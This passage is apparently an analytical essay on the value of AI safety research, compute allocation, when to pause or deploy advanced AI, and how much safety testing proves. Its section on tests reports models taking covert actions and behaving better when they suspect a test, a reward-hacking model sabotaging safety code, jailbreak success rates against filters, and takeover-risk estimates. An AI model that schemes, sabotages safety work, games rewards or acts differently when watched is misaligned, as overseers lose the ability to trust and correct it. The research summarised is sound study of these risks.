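Two posts from April 2026 attempt the missing step. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, on the forum LessWrong, gives a deliberately low estimate and a middle one:

| Assumption | Low estimate | Middle estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Reduction in risk by the whole field | 1% chance of 1% | 50% chance of 5% | 250 |
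| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Years of work by each | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Years of life saved per year of work | about 40 | 1 million | about 24,000 |

So a year of work saves either the remaining life of one person or the remaining lives of about 25,000. Most of the gap comes from the second row, the number the calculation was supposed to help with. Disagreements about population and life expectancy barely matter by comparison.

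The middle estimate is also too high even under its own assumptions, because the calculation treats a 5% reduction in risk as five percentage points. That is right only if extinction would otherwise be certain. If the initial risk is 10%, a 5% reduction is half a percentage point, and the benefit is a tenth as large.

Dividing the field's total effect by the number of researchers also gives an average, which is probably higher than the effect of adding one more researcher. According to a comment on an earlier estimate, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If returns are logarithmic and a field is ten times the smallest size at which it could succeed, the average researcher-year is worth 2.3 times as much as an additional one.

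In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, a first-year university student's attempt to choose a career, Hazem (2026) models the risk as falling by 5% of its current level each time the field's cumulative effort doubles. Under this model, one new researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to the charities that GiveWell recommends.

That post used a 0.75% probability of catastrophe and attributed it to a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25%. Using 25% would raise the result about thirtyfold. Hazem later corrected the attribution and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The figure of 5% per doubling has even weaker support. It came from a forum comment suggesting 5% to 10%, and Hazem says nobody has measured it.

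The value of another researcher-year depends heavily on how much each doubling of research lowers the risk. Hazem expects the field to accumulate about 15,000 researcher-years. If each doubling lowers the risk by 5% of its level, one more researcher-year at that point lowers it by about 5 millionths of its level. With a 5% risk and the placeholder loss of $100 trillion, that reduction is worth about $25 million. If a doubling lowers the risk by only 0.05% of its level, the same researcher-year is worth about $250,000, which might just cover a salary and some computing time. We don't know enough about the field to rule out either figure.

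### Gan's model of research and risk

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks more narrowly how the risk changes if a frontier company uses more of its chips for safety. The company has a fixed stock of computing power at any moment, and can use each chip to serve customers, make models more capable or make them safer.

The company initially gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. At these shares it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. In the baseline, a loss of control can happen only during those 18 months. The hazard rate is:

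λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability. The first term in the brackets is state risk, and the second is transition risk, which depends on how fast capability is growing. S is the stock of safety knowledge. It scales down the whole bracket, so anything the company learns lowers every later hazard by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on.

Knowledge grows each month by:

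0.086 × [½ + ½ √(s / 5%)]

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety. The first term in the bracket is learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the company learns by studying models already in use. The second term has diminishing returns. At a 5% share, halving the hazard takes about eight months of research. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, so halving the hazard takes a little under seven months.

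Gan then lets customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, with no slowdown in capability research. This is enough to raise the safety share to 14.8% throughout. Alternatively, the company can spend more than a third of its computing power on safety at the start and reduce the share in stages, for the same total sacrifice. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under each plan:

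| 5% safety share | 14.8% safety share throughout | Most of the extra safety work early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

At every initial level in the table, the constant share removes 38% of the cumulative risk and early spending removes a little under half.

Early spending on safety research removes more risk than later spending because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the risk in every month that follows, and three-quarters of the risk comes in the second half of the rise in capability. Customers also lose less service when the spending comes early. Computing power doubles every six months and the models improve, so a given share of the chips provides much less service at the start than at the end.

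Part of this advantage depends on the baseline assumption, which I find doubtful, that safety learning depends on the *share* of computing power. Under that assumption, the company learns as much from a third of a small stock as from a third of a stock eight times larger. If the actual number of chips matters, early research loses some of its advantage. Early knowledge would also be worth less if it went out of date.

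### Who should give up the computing power?

Moving a chip from capability research to safety research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each level of capability arrives, but it also adds months of state risk at each level. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning outweighs the added state risk, and a chip taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

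Taking computing power from capability research also affects customers more than it first appears to. Each percentage point taken delays the completion of that research by about three days, so customers wait longer both for better models and for the chips the research will no longer need. Gan calculates that the marginal chip should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once capability research is complete, and from capability research if they could use less.

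This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research, no matter how many chips customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety work at Anthropic should come out of capability research. That conclusion is a bit shaky, because the 73% includes free users and internal use as well as research.

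Once customers have given up about 30% of their services in the baseline, they value each further chip so highly that it is better to take any more chips for safety research from capability research, even if customers could use all the chips later.

### The inputs behind the 51%

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes the results as a conditional scenario. The learning rate of 0.086 is not based on measurement either. Gan chose it to reproduce the example's judgement that pacing would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the judged risk after pacing were 30%, early spending would reduce the risk to 43% instead of 51%. If it were 50%, early spending would reduce the risk to 58%.

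The model therefore can't show whether safety research works, because it starts from a judgement that research works well and calculates what follows. It is still useful for comparing early and late spending, because that comparison depends much less on the learning rate than the final probability does.

Some other changes nearly eliminate the benefit. In one of Gan's variants, the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, and a safety share of 14.5% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. In another, research is less productive, only part of the knowledge carries over to stronger models, and safety work also advances capability. There, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

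### What companies and funders spend

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relies on staff labelling the work as best they could, and the week may not have been typical. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If the week was typical and all of that spending went to research, safety's share would be about $330 million for the quarter. This is a rough upper limit, because some of the spending must have gone to other uses, but even half that amount would match Coefficient Giving's entire grant to Resolution.

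OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The $160 million grant is about 0.3% of that $50 billion, and the British AISI's £27 million programme is smaller still.

Hazem cites a count of about 1,100 people working on AI safety in September 2025, of whom about 600 did technical work. The technical staff was growing by about 21% a year. By a crude comparison, the safety workforce is falling behind quickly if computing power for capability research doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario.

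Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for far more spending on safety in *Science* in 2024, arguing that companies should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year.

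It is hard to turn any of this into a total for the field. Anthropic says it plans its computing as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload. Companies also have some freedom in what they call safety. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment, product development or both.

### What safety methods have achieved in tests

Some safety methods produce large, measurable changes in how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to stop models from taking covert actions, such as hiding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in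 o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

The trained models' reasoning also included more mentions of possibly being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers to prevent misuse. They trained the filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about forbidden content. In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary requests, but running the filters took 23.7% more computing power. In a public challenge shortly afterwards, four participants still got through all eight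 levels.

In a third experiment, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model then started to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to write code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Changing the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting cut this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated.

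These are real achievements, and the first cut a bad behaviour more than thirtyfold, but it would be a mistake to enter that figure in a model of existential risk. In Gan's units, a thirtyfold fall in the hazard equals about 40 months of safety research at the baseline rate, which is more than anyone would credit one training method with contributing to preventing a loss of control. The tests measured how often two particular models misbehaved in situations that researchers had thought of, whereas a catastrophe is more likely to come from a stronger model in a situation they hadn't anticipated.

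### Do the gains carry over to stronger models?

Before the researchers in the sabotage experiment found the better instructions, they tried ordinary safety training on chat conversations. The model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when it worked independently on longer tasks. A developer who had tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved. If a repair can fail to carry over between kinds of task within the same model, it could certainly fail to carry over to a much more capable one.

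Newer models don't always behave better. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its simulated exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, even though OpenAI had years of additional safety research to draw on. Its greater ability may explain part of the increase, since a model has to be able to devise an attack before it can carry it out.

Gan includes a variant in which some safety knowledge loses its value as models become more capable. Without extra safety work, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% in the baseline to 87%, and a safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 77%. The extra work removes about 29% of the cumulative risk, compared with 38% in the baseline. This loss is moderate, but a method that fails completely above some level of capability would do much worse.

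Some knowledge will probably last, too. Filters that sit outside a model can also screen the next model if its outputs are similar enough. In January 2026, Anthropic published a redesigned version of its filters that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used far less computing power than the previous version. A finding about why training goes wrong, such as the link between cheating and sabotage, may remain useful even after a specific fix stops working.

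### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI can do safety research, the shortage of researchers matters less, and companies can get more safety work done by adding computing power. In an early test in July 2025, Anthropic built AI agents to investigate other models. In one exercise, the agents had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A single agent succeeded in up to 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about what is possible now.

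Gan's variants show how much automation could reduce the risk. When half of the safety learning grows with the company's total computing power, which increases eightfold over the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe at a 5% safety share falls from 75% to 59%. Raising the safety share to 14.5% lowers the probability further to 35%, one of the largest improvements in any of the variants.

Gains in research productivity have to come early enough, however. In another variant, the productivity of safety research triples as models become more capable, yet the probability without extra safety work is 78%, slightly higher than in the baseline. That can happen only if productivity starts below its baseline level. The later improvement doesn't make up for the slow start because the company has already faced much of the danger by then.

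People also have to trust the results. The model that sabotaged safety code in 12% of attempts was doing the kind of work a company would want to automate. If human researchers have to check everything an AI produces, their time still limits the pace of research. Checking is easiest when a result has a clear test, such as whether a filter blocks a known attack, and much harder when researchers need to know whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at appearing so.

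AI also speeds up capability research. In Gan's baseline, the final model does capability research ten times as fast as the first one on the same chips. If AI speeds up safety research by the same factor, the company has about as much safety knowledge at each level of capability as it would have without automation. It may have less, because some of its learning comes from watching models in use, which takes months that a faster company no longer has.

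## When does delay lower total risk, and when does it only postpone it?

In the earlier example of a system with a 20% deployment risk, waiting a year helped only because safety research lowered that risk by more than the background risk the world faced in the same year. Each further year of delay helps only if the same is true of that year. How long to wait therefore depends on what makes AI safer and on whose deaths count.

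### Binder's rule

Damon Binder worked out such a rule in 2021, in what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. It uses the same set-up as the earlier example, except that humanity can deploy the system at any moment and faces a constant background hazard of extinction, d, until it does. The only aim is to reach the secure future, so it doesn't matter when that happens or how many people die of old age in the meantime.

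If r(t) is the deployment risk after a wait of t years, the chance of a good outcome is:

W(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − r(t))

Waiting another year lowers total risk if the chance of success, 1 − r, rises proportionally by more than that year's background risk. If the chance of success is 80% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the extra year must raise the chance of success above 80.08%.

Now suppose safety progress lowers the deployment risk at a constant rate, k. In a short time the risk falls by kr, and the background hazard costs d(1 − r). Humanity should deploy when the two are equal:

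kr = d(1 − r), so r = d / (d + k)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, k is about 0.105. With d at 0.1% a year, humanity should deploy when the risk reaches about 1%. Starting from a risk of 20%, reaching that level takes 29 years, and waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%. If d is 1% a year instead, humanity should deploy after eight years, when the risk is about 9%, and the chance of a good outcome is 84%.

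Very little progress is enough to justify some delay. With an initial risk of 20% and the lower background hazard, delay lowers total risk if that initial risk falls by more than 0.4% of its level each year, for example from 20% to 19.9%.

But d has to cover everything that could cause extinction during the wait, including AI models already in use. If those models carry a 1% risk a month, d is about 12% a year, and the risk threshold for deployment rises to 53%. Under the rule, humanity should then deploy the 20% system at once, provided it would end the danger from the existing models. The case for waiting holds again if the same research also makes the existing models safer.

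The rule compares deploying now only with waiting a moment longer, so following it can mean deploying too early. If researchers achieve nothing for four years and solve the problem in the fifth, the rule leads to deployment in the first year, although waiting five years would be much better. The rule is also based on the assumption that a successful deployment ends all danger. If some danger would continue afterwards, there is less reason to hurry.

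### Can faster progress be safer?

Binder treats the background hazard as given, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider how technology changes it. They point out that earlier studies usually compared technological growth with a perfectly safe standstill, although the world already contains dangerous technologies. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate could easily be high.

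The algebra is in an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). A catastrophe there is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Civilisation passes through each level once, so cumulative risk is the hazard at each level times the time spent there:

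cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

Suppose a dangerous stage of technology has a hazard of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, which gives an 18% probability of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 20 years and the probability is under 10%. At half the speed, it lasts 80 years and the probability is 33%. If progress stops halfway, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk in this example, but people at the time might think it was making the world more dangerous, because a higher hazard would arrive sooner and raise the risk over the next few years.

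In this model, a catastrophe is certain at any speed if the hazard never falls towards zero. Acceleration therefore either lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose from dying. A government that responds to this will give up more and more consumption for safety, so the hazard first rises with technology and then falls. With their example numbers, jumping ten years ahead raises the probability of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%.

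This second argument seems weaker for AI than for technology in general. It depends on policymakers spending more on safety as society gets richer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from optimal. A rise in AI capability that takes 18 months would also leave very little time for greater wealth to change anyone's priorities.

### When the danger comes from each step

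For transition risk, however, if every experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, delay only postpones that risk. Lowering the total requires cancelling some of the experiments.

Speed affects total risk if the risk of an experiment depends on how many others take place at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard, or risk per unit of time, grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same at ζ = 1, doubles at ζ = 2, and falls by about 30% at ζ = 0.5. For AI, a value above 1 is plausible, because a company that trains its next model before it has understood the last one takes each step with less knowledge.

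When both kinds of risk are present, there is a speed of progress that minimizes the total risk per step. As an invented example, suppose state risk is 0.1% a year and each step of progress adds a risk proportional to the speed, which is 0.4% at one step a year. The total is then 0.5% per step. At one step every two years it falls to 0.4%, half from each source. At one every four years it is back to 0.5%, and at one every ten years it is slightly over 1%. A moderate slowdown can therefore lower total risk, while a severe one can raise it.

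2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the 2025 version for business executives, goes much further, claiming that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". The passage it quotes doesn't support this. There, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate can then be finite, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

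### Safety that improves with the calendar

In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own main result. Let the hazard be the product of technology, A, and a second factor, x, which stands for policies and tools that improve with time and don't depend on A:

δ = A × x, with x = 1 / (1 + t)²

If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative risk over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. If technology stops growing, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. Stopping growth was fatal in the first model, but here it is the safest of the three cases because the protective factor keeps improving even when technology does not.

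A pause in AI lowers the eventual risk if something that makes AI safer keeps improving during it, and the case for buying time depends on that improvement. Binder's k is the speed of the improvement, and if k is zero, no pause is worthwhile, however long. The argument for spacing out dangerous steps also depends on such improvement, since a longer gap helps only if people use it to learn.

Some safety work can clearly be done during a pause. Researchers can study today's models and finish a series of six-month experiments, and governments can build ways of checking what data centres are doing. Other work has to wait for stronger models, either because researchers need to study those models or because the models would do the research. Suppose that in a normal year the deployment risk falls from 20% to 18%, and that four-fifths of this progress comes from working with newer and stronger models.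 A year-long pause would then lower the risk only to 19.6%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is also about speeding up all technology equally. Slowing AI while vaccines, computer security and verification tools continue to advance is a different policy. They say that delaying particular technologies may well lower risk more than changing the overall pace. Their work is therefore a strong argument against general stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing AI alone.

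### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's model, which counts only the interests of existing people, gives much earlier launch dates. The average person has about 40 years left, and he assumes they would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

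If people can also choose to wait, the calculation resembles Binder's. An expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate, m₀, of 2.5% a year, and an expectancy of 1,400 years to a rate, m₁, of 0.07%. Setting the gain from a little more waiting equal to the loss gives:

launch when r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This formula is nearly the same, but it uses the death rate of individuals instead of humanity's extinction hazard. That rate is 25 times higher, so waiting causes a much greater loss. The table starts from a 20% risk and uses an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year for Binder's rule. The waiting times under Bostrom's model come from Bostrom, and the other figures follow from the two formulas.

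| Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom: launch at | Bostrom: wait | Binder: launch at | Binder: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% or less | None | Any risk | None |
| 1% | 69% or less | None | 9% | 79 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 0.02% | 1.5 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting for a system that hardly gets safer. If it is very fast, researchers remove most of the risk within a year or two, and waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest when progress falls between these extremes. For a system with an 80% initial risk, it is about 14 years when the risk falls by 1% or 10% a year, but less than two years when it falls by 90% a year.

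These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the formula would give 6% instead of 19% as the risk at which to launch, and the eight-month wait in the third row would become almost eleven years. Discounting future years at 3% would also lengthen that wait, from eight months to 2.6 years. Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore rests mostly on very long lives, and nobody knows whether AI can provide them.

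### Why the best time to pause may be late

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and hope that their methods carry over. Once one exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at this point, followed by diminishing returns.

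In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Starting from a 20% risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and lowers the risk to about 10.5%. Waiting the same 1.3 years before the system existed, with the risk falling by 5% a year, would leave the risk at nearly 19%.

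This difference is behind Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several scenarios it is best to speed up development and then pause before deployment. He chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has observed them. The advice also requires a system that is safe to keep and study. If it could escape, or if another country could steal it, a pause with the finished system would carry heavy state risk. Bostrom models a milder version of this risk by doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause, which cuts the best wait in this scenario from 1.3 years to under seven months.

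Safety tests can also change the best launch date, and he models them separately. In that model, the developer has no fixed launch date and decides after each test result whether to launch.

Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm. If it comes too early and nothing dangerous happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A national ban could move the work to a less careful country, and an exemption for national security could move it into military programmes, where fewer outsiders can check it. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but these risks apply to some kinds of pause more than others.

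A company that pauses by using up part of its own lead avoids most of these problems, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to impose bad rules or go on too long. An international ban with inspections could prevent the work from moving elsewhere, but it would be the hardest to end. He suggests that two evenly matched countries might agree on something smaller, such as suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

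### The criticisms, and what future people change

The paper drew a lot of criticism on the forum LessWrong, mostly about whose interests it counts. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of life-years omits these wishes. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethical theory, but thinks it is worth working out as part of a broader one. He had considered concern for children, but thinks concern for elderly parents might roughly cancel it. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he left for later.

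Another critic argued that the moral assumption nearly determines the paper's answer. If each earlier generation had risked everything for a small chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This critic also complained that the paper presents its comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery as correct, without repeating that it depends on the moral assumption. Bostrom replied that governments put much more weight on their present citizens than on all possible future people. That seems true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a government can care more about living people and still think human extinction is much worse than eight billion ordinary deaths.

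Other readers asked why longevity medicine and cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, play such a small part. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He added that less advanced AI might speed up longevity research, which is another reason to pause late. Several commenters raised outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else permanently. The model leaves these out, and including them would increase the estimated harm from a bad launch.

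One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and reproduced his results except for one apparent misprint. The commenter then supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, by Bostrom's formula, falls from about 19% to about 6%. A modest concern for the future is therefore enough to overturn the advice to launch soon. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would follow Binder's rule and wait 29 years.

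### The pacing proposals of 2026

In a July open letter, AI company employees called for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and the number of signatures isn't evidence that one would work.

The most ambitious plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, also published in July, by the AI Futures Project, which presents the detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan relies on a slowdown that each side can verify, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, wants AI companies to be transparent about everything except the numerical weights that make up their models, so that outsiders can check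 their work. He told Axios that a delay would give society more time to solve the problems, which applies the same calendar-time assumption to law and politics as well as to research.

Weeks later, the AI Futures Project published four proposals that the United States could adopt alone. The most demanding is the monthly risk limit discussed earlier. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would reserve at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, whose results the companies would have to publish. The fourth would let companies use AI models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier.

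Gan's 75% and 40% also come from the proposals. They are illustrative judgements of the chance of irreversible AI takeover during the transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The 75% assumes that the transition runs at full speed and takes 18 months, while the 40% assumes a risk limit that still keeps the United States ahead of China. Both figures cover the whole transition, however long it lasts, so the estimate describes a real reduction in risk rather than just a delay. Neither figure covers what happens afterwards.

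The illustration also gives an average limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which is only loosely consistent with the 40%. If the companies' hazards add up, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months, before even the full-speed transition would be over. Over 30 months, which allows for a year's delay, it would reach 59%. To keep the total at 40% over those 30 months, each company would have to average under 0.6% a month.

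Gan calculates that, even at 1%, a limit of this kind can fit within a one-year delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the Project's estimate implies.

The AI Futures Project and Bostrom have very different outlooks, but they agree that extra time is most useful late in AI development. The Project expects a fixed limit on research computing to add most of its extra time while AI is less capable, when that time is less useful. Its authors all favour aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate coding, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether to start now.

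### Will rivals catch up?

If one developer delays, a less careful rival may launch first. Suppose a year's delay lowers the leader's deployment risk from 20% to 18%, but the rival's system would carry a 30% risk. If the delay creates more than a 1-in-6 chance that the rival launches first, it raises the overall risk.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. On this view, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. American companies' security is also too weak to keep out a determined government, so racing ahead might just produce better models for China to steal. If companies fixed their security during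 a slowdown, the United States could even end up with a larger lead.

These arguments are reasonable, but the year is an estimate, and the plan depends on noticing in time that a rival is catching up. A short lead may still be worth using. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting eight months lowers it from 20% to 18.6%. At the faster rates that Bostrom imagines once the system exists, the same wait would lower it to 12.5%. The Project estimates that pacing by the United States alone can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

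### Unused hardware and ideas

A pause in AI development doesn't necessarily stop people from making chips or thinking up new methods. When it ends, companies may have far more computing power and better methods, and capability could rise much faster than if development had never stopped. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since the world would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

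Capability research could speed up a lot after a pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of capability research. Suppose a company pauses that research for a year at the start of the 18-month transition and then returns to its usual allocation. The transition would then take only about eleven months, and the final system would arrive five months later than without the pause. If fast steps are riskier than slow ones, those eleven months could be more dangerous than the original 18. So a pause has to come with some limit on what happens afterwards, or with a lot of safety progress during it.

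The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and considers it a bigger problem for a long international agreement than for a short domestic pause. *Plan A* includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing capacity. This threat is meant to discourage either side from breaking the deal, but it is hard to count as purely protective.

Ideas are harder to control than chips. In the discussion of *Plan A*, one reader argued that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the spread of such research. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures. Another reader thought about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, so limits on hardware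 would slow ideas as well. If so, a long slowdown is much more practical, but if not, a treaty on data centres might mainly change who discovers the efficient method.

### What people lose by waiting

A delay also postpones whatever good the technology would do. Under Bostrom's assumptions, when deployment carries a 20% risk, waiting another year benefits people now alive only if that risk falls by at least 1.9 percentage points. The earlier example, in which a year's research lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, just meets this threshold. For someone concerned only with humanity's survival, a fall of 0.08 percentage points is enough.

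Pacing needn't withhold the benefits of existing AI. Under the proposal to reserve 70% of computing power for customers, people could keep using current models while the next ones took longer to arrive. During the delay, they would go without the next models' improvements. That loss might be small for someone writing software but very large for someone with an illness that only a better model could help cure.

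Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, then by his formula someone with ten years left should prefer an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait about four years.

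## What is the information from adversarial testing worth?

Testing lowers the risk only if someone acts on the result, as the earlier example of a perfect test showed. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, so it is zero if no result would change the decision.

### An imperfect test

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. The available test catches a dangerous system 60% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, the average results would be:

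| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Safe | 720 | 80 | 800 |

Of the 800 systems that pass, 80 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 10%. A failure raises it to 60%, because 120 of the 200 systems that fail are dangerous. If the developer deploys only after a pass, the chance of deploying a dangerous system falls from 20% to 8%, but there is also an 8% chance of holding back a safe one. If the developer deploys whatever the result, the chance of deploying a dangerous system stays at 20%, so the test is worth nothing.

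Suppose that a safe system brings $1 billion of benefits and a dangerous one does $4 billion of harm. Deploying without a test has an expected value of zero (0.8 × $1 billion − 0.2 × $4 billion). Deploying only after a pass has an expected value of $400 million (0.72 × $1 billion − 0.08 × $4 billion). The test is therefore worth $400 million, half as much as a perfect one.

The same test is worthless if the harm is much smaller or much larger, because the result wouldn't change the decision. If a dangerous system did less than about $670 million of harm, deploying would be best even after a failure. If it did more than $9 billion, holding the system back would be best even after a pass, because the remaining 10% risk that it is dangerous is too high. For anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as a successful deployment is good, passing a test this weak isn't a good enough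 reason to deploy.

But that calculation assumes the people who see the result would otherwise have made the best decision. If the developer was going to deploy anyway, and a dangerous system would do $20 billion of harm, a rule that requires the system to pass the test prevents $2.4 billion of expected harm and gives up only $80 million of benefits.

### What a clean record proves

In practice nobody knows that a test catches 60% of dangerous systems. Testers often run a system many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

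p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what people believed before the test.

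Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would produce three million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

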